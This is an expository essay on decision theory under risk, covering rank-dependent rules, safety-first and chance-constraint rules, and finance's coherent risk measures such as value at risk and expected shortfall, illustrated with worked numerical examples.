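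In 1982 Mark Machina introduced a way to analyse many rules at once. If the value an agent gives to lotteries changes smoothly with their probabilities, then for small changes around any given lottery the agent behaves like an expected-utility maximiser. Machina called the utility function for these small changes the local utility function, and it can differ from one lottery to another. For example, under the p² rule with three prizes, an agent halfway between L4 and L3 needs 19.9 extra percentage points of chance of $5 million to make up for each extra point of risk of $0. Halfway between L2 and L1, it needs only 2.1. Both Allais trades offer ten, so the agent refuses the first and accepts the second. Machina suggested that people's local utility functions generally become more risk-averse as the lotteries improve, which would explain the Allais choices without assuming a particular formula.

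### Dominance as a first test

An agent who prefers a stochastically dominated lottery fails even the least demanding standard of coherence. Ranking lotteries by the mean minus the variance leads to this failure, as does ranking them by the mean minus twice the standard deviation. An even chance of 0 or 4 has a mean of 2 and a variance of 4, so the first rule scores it −2 and ranks it below a sure 0, which it dominates. The rule penalises the 4 for being far from the mean, just as it would penalise a loss. If the variance is multiplied by a smaller constant, the failure still appears, but at larger prizes.

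Karl Borch, an insurance theorist, argued in 1969 that the trouble affects any rule based on the mean and variance alone. Johnstone and Lindley (2013), in *Mean-Variance and Expected Utility*, illustrate his argument with two tickets. Suppose an investor is indifferent between any asset with a mean of 10 and a variance of 225 and any asset with a mean of 20 and a variance of 625. The investor must then be indifferent between ticket A, which pays 25 or −5 on a coin toss, and ticket B, which pays 45 or −5, because the tickets have those means and variances. But no one should be indifferent between them, because B is as good as A if it loses and better if it wins.

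Borch concluded that indifference curves for mean and variance cannot exist. Johnstone and Lindley think this goes too far, because the example shows only that the investor cannot be indifferent between every pair of assets with those means and variances. The problem doesn't arise if, for example, all the available assets have normal distributions. Without such a restriction, an expected-utility maximiser can rank lotteries by mean and variance alone only if its utility function is quadratic, such as u(x) = 2ax − x². This function falls once x exceeds a, so the agent would then prefer less money to more.

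In 2009 Fabio Maccheroni and colleagues modified mean-variance preferences so that a lottery never ranks above one that dominates it. But *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection* (2024) points out that the two can still rank equal. The modified rule in effect caps high payoffs. If the original rule is the mean minus the variance, the modified rule gives an even chance of 0 or 4 the same score as an even chance of 0 or 1.

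One attraction of the original rule is that the score of two independent gambles together is the sum of their separate scores. *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (2018) shows that, among measures that give a finite value to every gamble whose mean, variance and higher moments are finite, only the mean has this property and also respects dominance.

Rules that transform the probability of each outcome separately have a different problem, which is that they can value a gamble at less than its worst prize. Suppose an agent multiplies each outcome by the square of its probability. An even chance of $100 or $101 is then worth ¼ × 100 + ¼ × 101 = $50.25, less than a certain $100, because the weights add up to only ½. Starmer credits Peter Fishburn with noticing in 1978 that rules of this form always violate dominance in some choices, unless the weights equal the probabilities.

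The same problem affects some proposals to ignore very small probabilities, an idea that goes back to Nicolaus Bernoulli and still has defenders. Suppose an agent ignores any outcome with a probability below 1 per cent and averages the rest. One lottery pays $1 or $2 on a coin toss. A second pays $1 on heads and, on tails, one of a hundred equally likely prizes from $101 to $200. Each of those prizes has a probability of 0.5 per cent, so the agent ignores them all and counts only the $1. It therefore prefers the first lottery, even though the second dominates it.

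An agent can avoid this by ignoring the best and worst 1 per cent of the whole distribution, however many outcomes they contain. This is a rank-dependent rule with a risk function that is flat near 0 and near 1. It never ranks a dominated lottery above the one that dominates it, but it assigns no value to removing a 0.5 per cent risk of ruin.

All rank-dependent rules pass this weaker test. If A dominates B, every improvement in the formula has at least as much weight for A as for B, because r never decreases. A therefore cannot have the lower value. If r always increases, as p² does, A has the higher value.

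### How finely to describe an outcome

To apply any of these formulas, we must first decide what counts as an outcome. How finely we divide outcomes affects risk-weighted values but not expected utility, which stays the same when we replace a group of outcomes with their average. Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, consider three equally likely outcomes worth 0, 1 and 2. Under the p² rule this gamble is worth 5/9. If we treat the lower two as one outcome and value it at ¼, which is what the rule gives for an even chance of 0 or 1, the gamble is worth only 4/9. Buchak therefore applies her theory only to final outcomes, whose value does not depend on any further facts about the world.

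Thoma and Weisberg reply that $1 million is not a final outcome, since a person who receives it may still fall ill or lose the money. They replace each prize in the Allais lotteries with a bell-shaped distribution of how well life might go, centred on 0, 1 or 2 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Under the p² rule, L3 is now worth 0.900 and L4 0.887, while L1 still ranks above L2. The agent now chooses as an expected-utility maximiser would, because L4 no longer has a certain outcome and its worst possibilities get extra weight too.

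A more cautious risk function does not generally restore the Allais preferences. When Thoma and Weisberg raised the exponent in r(p) = pˣ, the agent began to prefer L2 to L1 before it preferred L4 to L3. With a standard deviation of 0.1, exponents from 2.05 to almost 2.9 do restore the preferences, but the agent must then be almost completely certain that no misfortune will be as bad for it as $1 million is good. Thoma and Weisberg also consider even p² extreme. Someone who values every dollar equally and uses p² would refuse a coin toss to lose $100 or win $299.

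In *Replies to Commentators*, Buchak (2017) answers that bell-shaped distributions misrepresent how money affects a life. A million dollars makes very bad lives much less likely, so its distribution should have a high centre and a thin tail of bad cases. A life without it should have a lower centre and a thin tail of good ones. Buchak also thinks that $5 million should be worth less than twice as much as $1 million. If it is worth 1.3 times as much and the distributions are strongly lopsided, the p² rule gives the Allais preferences for spreads of up to 0.17. Buchak admits that these numbers are speculative. They also do not address Thoma and Weisberg's further objection that people choose L4 because it guarantees the million, not because of the financial security that millionaires enjoy later.

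Buchak's other answer is more convincing. People who consider the Allais lotteries treat the prizes as final because the thought experiment invites them to. Researchers have found similar preferences when the prizes are states of health, which are more plausibly valuable in themselves. If people should instead think of $1 million as a gamble, they are applying a reasonable principle to a case it does not fit.

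This defends the principle but limits its use. Thoma and Weisberg point out that, on Buchak's own account and given some plausible assumptions, agents who maximise risk-weighted expected utility make almost the same choices as agents who maximise ordinary expected utility when both describe outcomes in full. An agent can avoid the dependence on description by applying its rule to a fixed quantity, such as a fund's value at the end of the year, but it must then treat whatever happens to the money afterwards as irrelevant.

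## How do rules about falling below a threshold work?

Rank-dependent rules give worse outcomes extra weight by degrees, but people often worry about risk in a simpler way. They have a level that they must not fall below, such as the income a farming family needs to keep its land, and they care about the chance of falling below it, which we will call the chance of ruin. An agent can make this chance as small as possible, weigh it against the mean outcome at a fixed rate, or refuse to let it exceed a limit. Only the limit takes the agent outside expected utility theory.

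### Making ruin as unlikely as possible

In 1952 the economist A. D. Roy proposed that investors should put safety first. Harry Markowitz published his theory of portfolio choice in the same year, and both theories explain why investors spread their money over many assets. According to *Comment* (1974), a note in a finance journal, Markowitz's investor maximises expected utility, while Roy's wants to survive and chooses the portfolio with the lowest probability of disaster. The contrast is less sharp than it looks, as Levy and Sarnat (1972) called safety first "an expected utility principle" in the title of the article that prompted the note.

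If every outcome below the threshold has a utility of 0 and every other outcome has a utility of 1, the expected utility of a lottery is the chance of avoiding ruin. Roy's investor therefore satisfies all four axioms. The jump in utility at the threshold does not violate continuity, because that axiom is about gradual changes in probability. The investor may value $50 much more than $49, but moving a little probability from one to the other changes expected utility only a little.

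The trouble with Roy's rule is that it ignores how far an outcome is above or below the threshold. With a threshold of $50, the agent is indifferent between $50 and $5 million, and between $49 and nothing. It would give up a certain $49 for a 10 per cent chance of $50. It never prefers a stochastically dominated lottery to the one that dominates it, but it is often indifferent between the two.

A less crude agent might be unsure what level it needs to reach. *Expected Utility Without Utility* (Castagnoli and Li Calzi, 1996) showed that a lottery's expected utility can be read as the probability that it does at least as well as a random target that is independent of it. Suppose the agent in the earlier example, with utilities of 0 for $0, 0.7 for $50 and 1 for $100, has a target of $50 with probability 0.7 and $100 with probability 0.3. A certain $50 then meets the target with probability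 0.7. The risky lottery, with a 50 per cent chance of $50 and a 30 per cent chance of $100, meets it with probability 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.65. These probabilities equal the expected utilities we had before. The same construction works for any increasing utility function with an upper and a lower bound, because we can rescale it to run from 0 to 1 and treat the utility of each outcome as the probability that the target is no higher than that outcome. An agent can therefore care only about the chance of falling short and still maximise expected utility.

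The target must be independent of the lotteries. In *Benchmarking real-valued acts*, Castagnoli and LiCalzi (2006) treat an independent target as a special case of ranking options by their chance of doing at least as well as a benchmark. Suppose a fund manager's benchmark pays $100 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. A fund that pays the same always matches the benchmark. A fund that pays $100 on tails and nothing on heads does at least as well as the benchmark only half the time, although the two funds are identical as lotteries. A manager who prefers the first fund is not ranking lotteries, because the preference depends on whether each fund pays on heads or tails.

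Targets also matter when one person chooses on behalf of another. Abbas and Matheson, in *Utility*, note that an executive who sets a manager a fixed target is in effect asking the manager to use a utility function with a single step, and that the manager will then often choose options the executive would not. They propose giving each option its own target, set so that the chance of beating it equals the option's expected utility for the executive. A manager who picks the option most likely to beat its target will then also pick the one with the highest expected utility. In one of their examples, an option pays between $0 and $200, with a mean of $100. Its expected utility for a fairly risk-averse executive is about 0.9, so its target is about $44.

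### Putting a price on ruin

Someone who cares about both the mean and ruin could score each lottery by its mean minus a penalty multiplied by the probability of ruin. This score is also an expected utility. The utility of each outcome is the amount of money, minus the penalty if that amount is below the threshold. With a threshold of $50 and a penalty of $200, for example, $50 has a utility of 50 and $49 has a utility of −151.

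Markowitz proved that investors who rank assets solely by mean wealth and probability of ruin, and who accept the expected-utility axioms, must always require the same increase in mean wealth to accept an extra percentage point of ruin risk. Mixing two lotteries averages both their means and their chances of ruin, so the independence axiom makes the indifference curves straight and parallel. *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection* (Arzac, 1974) builds on this result.

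Arzac shows that such an investor behaves quite sensibly. Above the threshold, it never buys an asset at a fair price if there is any chance of ruin, but it always puts some money into an asset with a positive mean return. It also invests more in risky assets as it gets richer. Below the threshold it seeks risk, which Markowitz regarded as a defect. Arzac answers that for someone already below subsistence, taking a risk may be better than having no chance of escape, and cites supporting research on Pakistani farmers and American oil prospectors.

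Money above and below the threshold need not have constant marginal utility. Diecidue and van de Ven (2008), in *Aspiration level, probability of success and failure, and expected utility*, start with ordinary expected utility and add terms for the overall probabilities of success and failure. They find that this is equivalent to expected utility with a utility function that jumps at the aspiration level. The model can describe a person who is risk-averse in some choices and risk-seeking in others. Experimenters have found that aspiration levels affect risky choices.

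Such reversals can also happen without a jump. Larbi Alaoui and Antonio Penta have classified the ways in which an agent who satisfies the expected-utility axioms can switch between avoiding and seeking risk at a threshold. Their slides *Attitudes Toward Success and Failure*, presented in July 2026, give the example of a utility function equal to −ln(1 − x) for losses and x/2 for gains, with the threshold at zero. If a gamble gains 1 with probability ¾ and loses 1 otherwise, the agent prefers getting the gamble's mean for certain (utility 0.25) to taking the gamble (expected utility 0.202). If the chance of gaining is only ¼, the agent prefers the gamble (−0.395) to its mean (−0.405).

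In *Attitudes Towards Success and Failure*, Alaoui and Penta (2022) say that an agent shows failure avoidance if it will gamble to escape a failure for any success, however narrow. For example, a student who expects to fail might take a risky resit for even a small chance of passing. An agent shows success attachment if it will gamble for a given success even when the alternative is a near miss, like a salesperson who takes a risk to reach a bonus target instead of settling for just under it. Both agents become cautious once success is likely enough. If the utility function is continuous, failure avoidance requires it to be steeper just below the threshold than just above, and success attachment requires the opposite. Alaoui and Penta therefore conclude that an agent can have both attitudes only if its utility jumps at the threshold, as it does when there is a fixed penalty for ruin.

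The other two patterns are the opposite. A household with failure resignation turns down a gamble with a small chance of solvency but takes a similar one once success becomes likely. A firm with success seeking expands only when it has a good enough chance of reaching its growth target. No agent can have both of these attitudes at the same threshold. All four patterns are consistent with expected utility theory, so a person who becomes reckless or timid near an important threshold need not be violating any of its axioms.

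### Setting a limit

The rule that does violate the axioms maximises the mean while keeping the chance of ruin at or below a fixed limit. Economists associate it with Telser (1955), in *Safety First and Hedging*, and such a limit is called a chance constraint. Unlike a penalty, the limit does not count extra risk against an option until the limit is exceeded, and then no increase in the mean can compensate.

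The rule does not rank options whose chance of ruin exceeds the limit. Roumasset (2023), in *Lexicographic Ordering and Loss Aversion among Low-Income Farmers*, notes that this gap matters because a poor farmer may have no technique that is safe enough. He fills it with a rule called lexicographic safety first, named after the way a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. This rule ranks any option within the limit above any option over it. It ranks options within the limit from highest to lowest mean. It ranks options over the limit from lowest to highest chance of ruin, and breaks ties in favour of the higher mean.

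Suppose ruin means ending the year in debt, and the limit is 5 per cent. An investor has three options, A, B and C, and can also toss a fair coin to choose between any two of them.

| Lottery | Chance of ruin | Mean ($ thousand) | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 100 | Yes |
| B | 0% | 90 | Yes |
| C | 8% | 100 | No |
| Half A, half C | 6% | 100 | No |
| Half B, half C | 4% | 95 | Yes |

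The investor prefers A to B, because both are within the limit and A has the higher mean. But it prefers the mixture of B and C to the mixture of A and C, because the second mixture exceeds the limit. This violates independence, since both mixtures contain C in the same proportion. Such a reversal can also be used to construct a money pump.

The investor's preference depends on how much of each mixture is C. If C makes up no more than a quarter, both mixtures are within the limit and the investor prefers the one with A. If C makes up more than a quarter, the investor prefers the one with B. B becomes more attractive when C uses up some of the allowance because B leaves the whole 5 per cent free for other risks, while A leaves only one percentage point.

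A penalty cannot produce this pair of preferences. If it subtracts λ thousand dollars from mean wealth for each percentage point of ruin probability, A beats B only if 100 − 4λ > 90, so λ must be below 2.5. The mixture of B and C beats the mixture of A and C only if 95 − 4λ > 100 − 6λ, so λ must also be above 2.5.

The limit also violates betweenness. The investor prefers B to C, but prefers a coin toss between them to either one. The mixture it likes best is five parts C to three parts B, which has exactly a 5 per cent chance of ruin and a mean of $96,250. An investor with a limit can prefer a mixture because it uses more of the risk the limit allows, whereas the investor with the p² risk function dislikes mixtures of equally good lotteries.

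The rule violates continuity, though A, B and C don't show this, because mixing a little C into A keeps the chance of ruin below 5 per cent and the mixture is still better than B. The violation appears if we replace A with a lottery that has the same mean but a chance of ruin of exactly 5 per cent. This lottery is better than B, and B is better than C, but any mixture of it with C takes the chance of ruin over the limit and is therefore worse than B. Requiring the chance of ruin to be strictly less than 5 per cent does not solve the problem. Under that rule, a lottery with a mean of 100 and no chance of ruin is better than one with a mean of 90 and no chance of ruin, which is better than one with a mean of 100 and a 5 per cent chance of ruin. But any mixture of the first and last has a mean of 100 and a chance of ruin below 5 per cent, so none is worse than the second.

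The completed rule violates two of the four axioms, but it passes the least demanding test of coherence because it compares any two lotteries, its ranking is transitive, and it respects stochastic dominance. A lottery that dominates another has a higher mean and no greater chance of ruin, so the rule ranks it higher at whichever stage the comparison is decided. In this respect the rule is better than the mean minus the variance, which fails the test.

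In 1963 Shinji Kataoka suggested a variant that fixes the probability and lets the threshold vary. The agent scores each option by the highest income that the option has at most, say, a 5 per cent chance of falling below, and chooses the option with the highest score. This score is closely related to what banks call value at risk. Kataoka's rule also violates independence. A certain $50 scores 50, and a 96 per cent chance of $60, with nothing otherwise, scores 60. If each is mixed half-and-half with a 92 per cent chance of $100, the ranking reverses, because the first mixture has a 4 per cent chance of paying nothing and scores 50, while the second has a 6 per cent chance and scores 0.

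### A portfolio that no fixed price would select

Arzac sees a further problem beyond the violations of continuity and independence. Those who recommend a limit usually admit that an investor should consider how much it lowers mean wealth when choosing it. He therefore suggests finding the best portfolio for every possible limit and then choosing among these portfolios. He shows with an example that some of them may still be wrong for anyone who accepts the expected-utility axioms.

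In the example, an investor with a survival level of 0.5 can divide their wealth between two assets. The first returns 0, 0.25 or 4, and the second returns 0, 0.25 or 1. No division brings the chance of ruin below 35 per cent.

| Share in the first asset | Chance of ruin | Mean wealth | Limits for which this is the best portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 35% | 0.89 | 35% to just under 55% |
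| Two thirds | 55% | 0.97 | 55% to just under 75% |
| All | 75% | 1.12 | 75% and above |

An investor with a limit of 60 per cent puts two thirds of its wealth in the first asset. But choosing between the other two portfolios by tossing a coin would also give a 55 per cent chance of ruin, with a mean of just over 1. An expected-utility maximiser values the coin toss at the average of the two portfolios' values, so at least one of them must be better than the two-thirds portfolio. The investor should put everything in the first asset if it would give up less than about 0.006 of mean wealth to reduce the chance of ruin by one percentage point, and half if it would give up more.

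This is a good objection to using a limit as a convenient stand-in for trading risk against return at a fixed rate. It is weaker against someone who thinks that the return required for each extra unit of risk should rise as the risk grows. That person has already rejected independence, and if no coin toss is on offer, the two-thirds portfolio may be a reasonable compromise. The problem disappears if the assets' returns follow a joint normal distribution with means above the survival level. Arzac proves that every limit then selects a portfolio that some fixed rate would also select. But an investor would get the same portfolios by trading off mean and variance, so the limit offers nothing new.

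### Giving up continuity but keeping independence

Defenders of a limit might hope to reject only continuity, which many people find the least compelling axiom. Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that an agent whose preferences are complete, transitive and satisfy independence still maximises expected utility, even without continuity, but the utility of each outcome is a list of numbers instead of a single one. The agent compares the first numbers on the lists and moves on to the next only if they tie. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1989), in *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty*, give an example from the economist John Chipman of an investor who minimises the probability of ruin and uses mean wealth only to choose between equally safe options.

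Roumasset's rule also compares two numbers in order, but its first number is not an expected utility. The rule treats every chance of ruin below the limit as equal to the limit, so 0 and 4 per cent count as a tie. This rounding makes the rule violate independence. If we set the limit at zero, the tie disappears and the rule becomes Chipman's. It then ranks B above A, and the mixture of B and C above the mixture of A and C, as independence requires.

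Chipman's investor, however, would take a certain $1 over a gamble that offers $1 million with a one-in-a-billion chance of ruin. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) describe this kind of priority with an axiom called Safety First, under which some outcome is so bad that the agent ranks any lottery with a positive chance of it below every lottery without it. In their illustration, an agent moving between states gives up a high reward to take a safer route, and goes for the reward only from a state where both routes are equally dangerous. Their concern is critical safety requirements in AI systems. They find that lexicographic preferences preserve many useful properties of ordinary rewards in a sequence of choices, whereas constraints do not.

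An agent that gives up continuity may also be unable to rank lotteries by giving each a single number. Shakerinava and colleagues note that no assignment of numbers to the points of a square can preserve their lexicographic order. The same applies to Roumasset's rule, which, above the limit, ranks lotteries first by chance of ruin and then by mean. The agent can still choose, but its dislike of an extra percentage point of risk can't be expressed as an amount of mean wealth.

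The philosopher Johan Gustafsson argues that violating continuity is irrational as well as inconvenient. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, he describes someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and prefers one to sudden death, but will not accept any chance of death to get the second bar. Suppose this person has a lottery that will almost certainly yield two candy bars but otherwise brings death. They will pay some fixed amount to swap it for two candy bars for certain, however small the chance of death. A trader can therefore collect the payment and almost certainly give nothing in return.

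Gustafsson calls this "almost a money-pump argument" because the customer does get something for the money, the removal of a risk. To conclude that the customer is irrational, he needs a further principle that forbids paying a fixed amount for a change that is arbitrarily unlikely to matter. He grants that this principle may be less plausible than the one against ordinary exploitation, though he still finds it compelling. Someone who regards death as infinitely worse than losing a candy bar has no reason to accept it. Gustafsson makes a better complaint about the reverse case, where an agent regards some prize as infinitely good. Such an agent should be willing to pay any finite amount for the slightest increase in its chance of the prize, which seems fanatical. But fanaticism is a fault in what the agent values and does not show that the agent's preferences conflict.

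An agent that limits its chance of ruin to 5 per cent gives extreme priority to reducing that chance only when it is above the limit. If the chance is 4 per cent, the agent will pay nothing to lower it to 3 per cent. If it is 5.0001 per cent, the agent will give up almost all of its mean wealth to lower it to 5 per cent. The agent can cross the road to pick up a $10 bill, which Chipman's investor cannot do if death counts as ruin. But it has to explain why it values such a tiny reduction in risk so highly when it places no value on a much larger reduction below the limit.

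### What could justify the limit?

Some reasons for having a threshold do not justify a limit on the probability of falling below it. *Continuation-Performance Decomposition in Dynamic Games with Irreversible Failure* (2026) argues that Roy and Kataoka assume that survival has priority, and tries to derive that priority from the irreversibility of some failures. If an agent's activity ends when it fails, there is no later performance to weigh against the failure. This may explain why ruin differs in kind from an ordinary loss, but not why a 4.9 per cent chance of ruin should not matter while a 5.1 per cent chance should be unacceptable.

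Roumasset defends the limit as a rule that people can actually follow. Rice farmers in the Philippines can identify an income below which they might have to sell a water buffalo and then be unable to prepare their land. They can discard any technique that is too likely to leave them below that income, and choose the most profitable of the rest. He argues that maximising expected utility has no comparable procedure, and that finding the best choice when information is costly leads to an infinite regress. The rule also gives different predictions from theories in which farmers avoid variable profits, because a technique can make profits more variable without raising the chance of falling below the critical income. Economists had thought that poor farmers used too little fertiliser because it made their profits more variable, but Roumasset concludes that aversion to loss did not hold back its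 use in his Philippine case.

Still, this argument does not favour a limit over a penalty. Both rules require the farmer to estimate a mean and a probability of ruin, and subtracting a penalty from the mean is no harder than comparing the probability with 5 per cent. A limit does have an advantage when one person supervises another. A board can check whether a fund manager has stayed below a 5 per cent chance of ruin without agreeing on how much money a percentage point of that risk is worth, and the manager cannot justify exceeding the limit by promising a high return. Like a speed limit, the threshold can be useful even if danger does not begin exactly there.

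A limit can also reflect a real cutoff. If a lender will withdraw its loan from any firm whose estimated chance of bankruptcy exceeds 5 per cent, a rise from 4.9 to 5.1 per cent is very costly for the firm. But the firm can count losing the loan as one of the outcomes, and then it no longer needs a special rule.

Without a reason of this kind, the exact limit is hard to defend as a description of what an agent cares about. Arzac points out that no limit is best for an investor before we know which combinations of mean and risk are available. The probabilities are also only estimates, and a tiny revision to them can force an agent with a fixed limit to abandon a plan, however high its mean.

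The agent could replace the sharp limit with a gradual penalty. Suppose it scores each lottery by its mean in thousands of dollars minus (p/5)¹⁰, where p is the chance of ruin in percentage points. This penalty is negligible for small risks and enormous for large ones, but the difference between 4.9 and 5.1 per cent is worth only about $400. The rule satisfies continuity and respects dominance. A scores 99.9 and B scores 90, so the agent prefers A. But the mixture of A and C scores 93.8 and the mixture of B and C scores 94.9, so the preference still reverses. The gradual penalty therefore removes the abrupt change at 5 per cent, but the rule still violates independence.

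## What does finance mean by a coherent measure of risk?

"Coherent" has a fourth meaning in finance, where it describes measures of risk instead of agents. Regulators want to know how much capital a bank should hold against possible losses, so they need a measure that gives each portfolio a single number. In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) proposed four conditions for such a measure and called any measure that meets them coherent.

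- Monotonicity. If one portfolio never does worse than another, its risk is no higher. A bank should not need more capital to cover smaller losses.
- Translation invariance. Adding $10 in cash to a portfolio lowers its risk by $10. Risk is then an amount of money, and a bank can bring a risk of $80 down to zero by setting aside $80.
- Positive homogeneity. Doubling every holding doubles the risk, and likewise for any other positive multiple. It then makes no difference whether the bank counts in dollars or cents.
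- Subadditivity. The risk of two portfolios held together is at most the sum of their separate risks, since gains on one may offset losses on the other. A bank can then control its total risk by giving each trading desk a limit.

*Coherent Measures of Risk* mainly criticises value at risk, the measure most banks used. David Heath, in a talk with the same title, complained that value at risk can discourage diversification and does not let a firm divide a risk limit among its activities. Both complaints are about subadditivity, the only one of the four conditions that value at risk violates.

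### Two bonds

A portfolio's value at risk at the 95 per cent level is the smallest amount for which the chance of losing more is at most 5 per cent. Capping value at risk at $1 million is therefore the same as requiring that the chance of losing more than $1 million be at most 5 per cent, which is a chance constraint. Expected shortfall at the same level is the average loss in the worst 5 per cent of cases.

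Suppose two bonds default independently of each other. Each has a 4 per cent chance of losing $100 and otherwise loses nothing. An investor can buy one bond or half of each.

| Portfolio | Chance of losing $50 | Chance of losing $100 | Mean loss | Value at risk | Expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bond | 0 | 4% | $4 | $0 | $80 |
| Half of each | 7.68% | 0.16% | $4 | $50 | $51.60 |

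One bond has a 96 per cent chance of losing nothing, so its value at risk is zero. A portfolio with half of each bond has a 7.84 per cent chance of some loss, which is more than 5 per cent, so its value at risk is $50. Diversifying looks riskier by this measure, although every agent with a concave utility function for money likes the portfolio at least as much as one bond.

Expected shortfall, here the average loss in the worst 5 per cent of cases, puts the portfolios in the opposite order. One bond loses $100 in four of those five percentage points and nothing in the other, for an average of $80. Half of each bond loses $100 in 0.16 points and $50 in the other 4.84, for an average of $51.60.

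The example shows two faults in rules that depend only on the chance of crossing a threshold. Like Roy's rule, they take no account of how large the loss is once the threshold is crossed. If each bond lost $1 million instead of $100, the value at risk of one bond would still be zero. They can also penalise diversification. An investor who accepts at most a 5 per cent chance of losing anything can buy one bond but not half of each. Whether diversification is penalised depends on the threshold. An investor who accepts at most a 1 per cent chance of losing more than $60 can buy half of each but not one bond.

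Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, use a similar pair of bonds that never default together to show that the definition of the tail matters. A simpler measure, the average of all losses at least as large as the value at risk, penalises diversification too. The value at risk of one bond is zero, so this average includes every outcome and comes to only $4, but for half of each bond it is about $51. Expected shortfall avoids this by counting exactly 5 per cent of the probability, even if that means counting only part of an outcome's probability. It also changes gradually with the chosen level, whereas the value at risk of one bond jumps from $0 to $100 as the level passes 96 per cent.

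Expected shortfall is subadditive because it is the highest mean loss over a set of probability distributions. Artzner and colleagues showed that every coherent measure can be written this way. For expected shortfall, the set contains every distribution that makes no event more than 20 times as likely as it really is. For one bond, the worst of these distributions raises the chance of default from 4 to 80 per cent, which gives a mean loss of $80. The distribution that is worst for two portfolios together gives each of them a mean loss no higher than its own worst case, so their combined risk is at most the sum of their separate risks.

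### Portfolios and coin tosses

Subadditivity is about holding two positions at once, while independence is about leaving to chance which of two positions one gets. An investor who tosses a coin to decide which bond to buy has the same 4 per cent chance of losing $100 as one who simply picks a bond, whereas splitting the money between the bonds reduces the risk. Since none of the four conditions involves coin tosses, a measure can satisfy them all and still violate independence.

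Expected shortfall is such a measure. An agent that minimises it prefers a certain loss of $70 to one bond, because the bond's expected shortfall is $80. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent faces the chosen option or loses nothing. If the agent chooses the $70 loss, it has a 50 per cent chance of losing $70, so the worst 5 per cent of cases are all losses of $70 and the expected shortfall is still $70. If the agent chooses the bond, it has a 2 per cent chance of losing $100 and the expected shortfall falls to $40, so it now prefers the bond.

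The agent also violates betweenness. It is indifferent between one bond and a certain loss of $80, but it prefers either to a coin toss between them, which has an expected shortfall of $88. The agent with the p² risk function dislikes mixtures in the same way, because minimising expected shortfall is also a rank-dependent rule. For expected shortfall, utility equals money, and the risk function r(p) is 0 up to p = 0.95 and then rises linearly to 1. The worst 5% of the distribution gets 20 times its ordinary weight, and the rest gets none. For value at risk, r jumps from 0 to 1 at 0.95, which puts all the weight on a single point of the distribution.

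Many other rules lie between these and the plain mean. *Spectral Aggregation of Quantile Preferences* (2026) describes spectral risk measures, which are weighted mixtures of points on the distribution or of tail averages. If the weights never increase from worse outcomes to better ones, the measure is a mixture of expected shortfalls at different levels, and it satisfies all four conditions because every expected shortfall does. The p² rule is such a measure when an agent applies it directly to money. It assigns a risk of $7.84 to one bond and about $7.69 to a portfolio of half of each. Since the p² rule violates independence, an agent can be coherent in finance's sense without satisfying the expected-utility axioms.

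Few people would want to minimise expected shortfall alone. Such an agent would pay up to $80 to get rid of a bond with a mean loss of $4, and would give up any gain outside the worst 5 per cent of cases for a slight improvement within them. Averaging expected shortfall with the mean loss gives a more moderate measure that is still coherent, but the agent's preferences still violate independence. The agent prefers a certain loss of $40, which scores 40, to one bond, which scores 42. If a coin toss again decides whether the agent faces the loss, the $40 loss scores 30 and the bond scores 21, so the agent prefers the bond.

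The four conditions also do not guarantee consistency over time. *Equivalence Between Time Consistency and Nested Formula* (Gérard, De Lara and Chancelier, 2019) shows this with an example for expected shortfall.

### The case for choosing by quantiles

Value at risk has its own axiomatic defence. Fadina, Liu and Wang (2022), in *One axiom to rule them all*, report that banks still used it widely despite a proposal in the Basel Accords, the international standards for bank capital, to replace it with expected shortfall. Apart from its sign, value at risk is a quantile, a point on the distribution with a given share of the probability below it. The median, for example, is the quantile with half the probability below it.

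Manski (1988), in *Ordinal utility models of decision making under uncertainty*, proposed that an agent might choose the option with the highest median utility, or the highest value of some other quantile. This agent only needs to rank outcomes from worst to best, so it doesn't have to find a utility scale without the expected-utility axioms. Changing the numbers assigned to outcomes while keeping their order never changes which lottery has the higher median. Rostek (2010), in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, recommends the rule for outcomes such as careers or school grades, which people can rank without saying how far apart they are. Quantiles also exist for distributions whose tails are so heavy that they have no mean.

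An agent that wants to rely only on the ranking of outcomes has almost no choice but to use quantiles. Chambers (2009) proved in *An Axiomatization of Quantiles on the Domain of Distribution Functions* that quantiles are the only measures that respect dominance, satisfy a technical continuity condition, and ensure that relabelling the outcomes relabels the lottery's value in the same way. Fadina and colleagues showed that a slightly stronger version of the relabelling condition is enough by itself to single out quantiles.

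To see part of the reason, suppose a measure values an even chance of $0 or $100 at $40. We can stretch the scale so that 40 becomes 60 while 0 and 100 stay where they are. The lottery has not changed, so its value must still be 40, but the relabelling condition requires it to be 60. The measure avoids this contradiction only if it values the lottery at $0 or $100. A lottery's value must therefore always be one of its outcomes, and the rest of the proof shows that it must come from the same position in every distribution.

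Rostek derives the rule from preferences between acts whose probabilities are not given. Under her central axiom, every act has a pivotal event. Outcomes on other events can change without affecting the agent's preferences, as long as those better than the pivotal outcome do not fall below it and those worse do not rise above it. The quantile reflects the agent's attitude to risk. At the lowest quantile the agent considers only the worst outcome, and at the highest only the best. In between, a lower quantile means greater aversion to downside risk.

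An agent of this kind can be indifferent between two lotteries even when one dominates the other, because they may differ only at quantiles it ignores. *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?* (Manski and Mullahy, 2025) describes Manski's solution, which is to compare a second quantile if the first ones tie, then a third, and so on. But this does not make the agent care about the size of a loss. Rostek acknowledges that quantile maximisation does not capture a preference for diversification and should not be used where the spread of outcomes matters.

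That is a serious limitation where money is at stake. A homeowner who maximises the 5 per cent quantile of wealth, and whose house has a 4 per cent chance of burning down, will pay nothing for fire insurance. The uniqueness theorems are a good argument for quantiles when outcomes can only be ranked, but they give us no reason to ignore the fact that losing a house is far worse than paying a premium.

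### Objections to the four conditions

Homogeneity is the most doubtful condition. A bank that must sell a million shares in a day will probably get a worse price per share than one that sells a thousand, so a position a thousand times as large can be more than a thousand times as risky. This also counts against subadditivity, which implies that two identical positions are at most twice as risky as one. A merger can also create risk, because the creditors of one company usually cannot claim the assets of a separate company, but after a merger a large loss in one business can bring down both.

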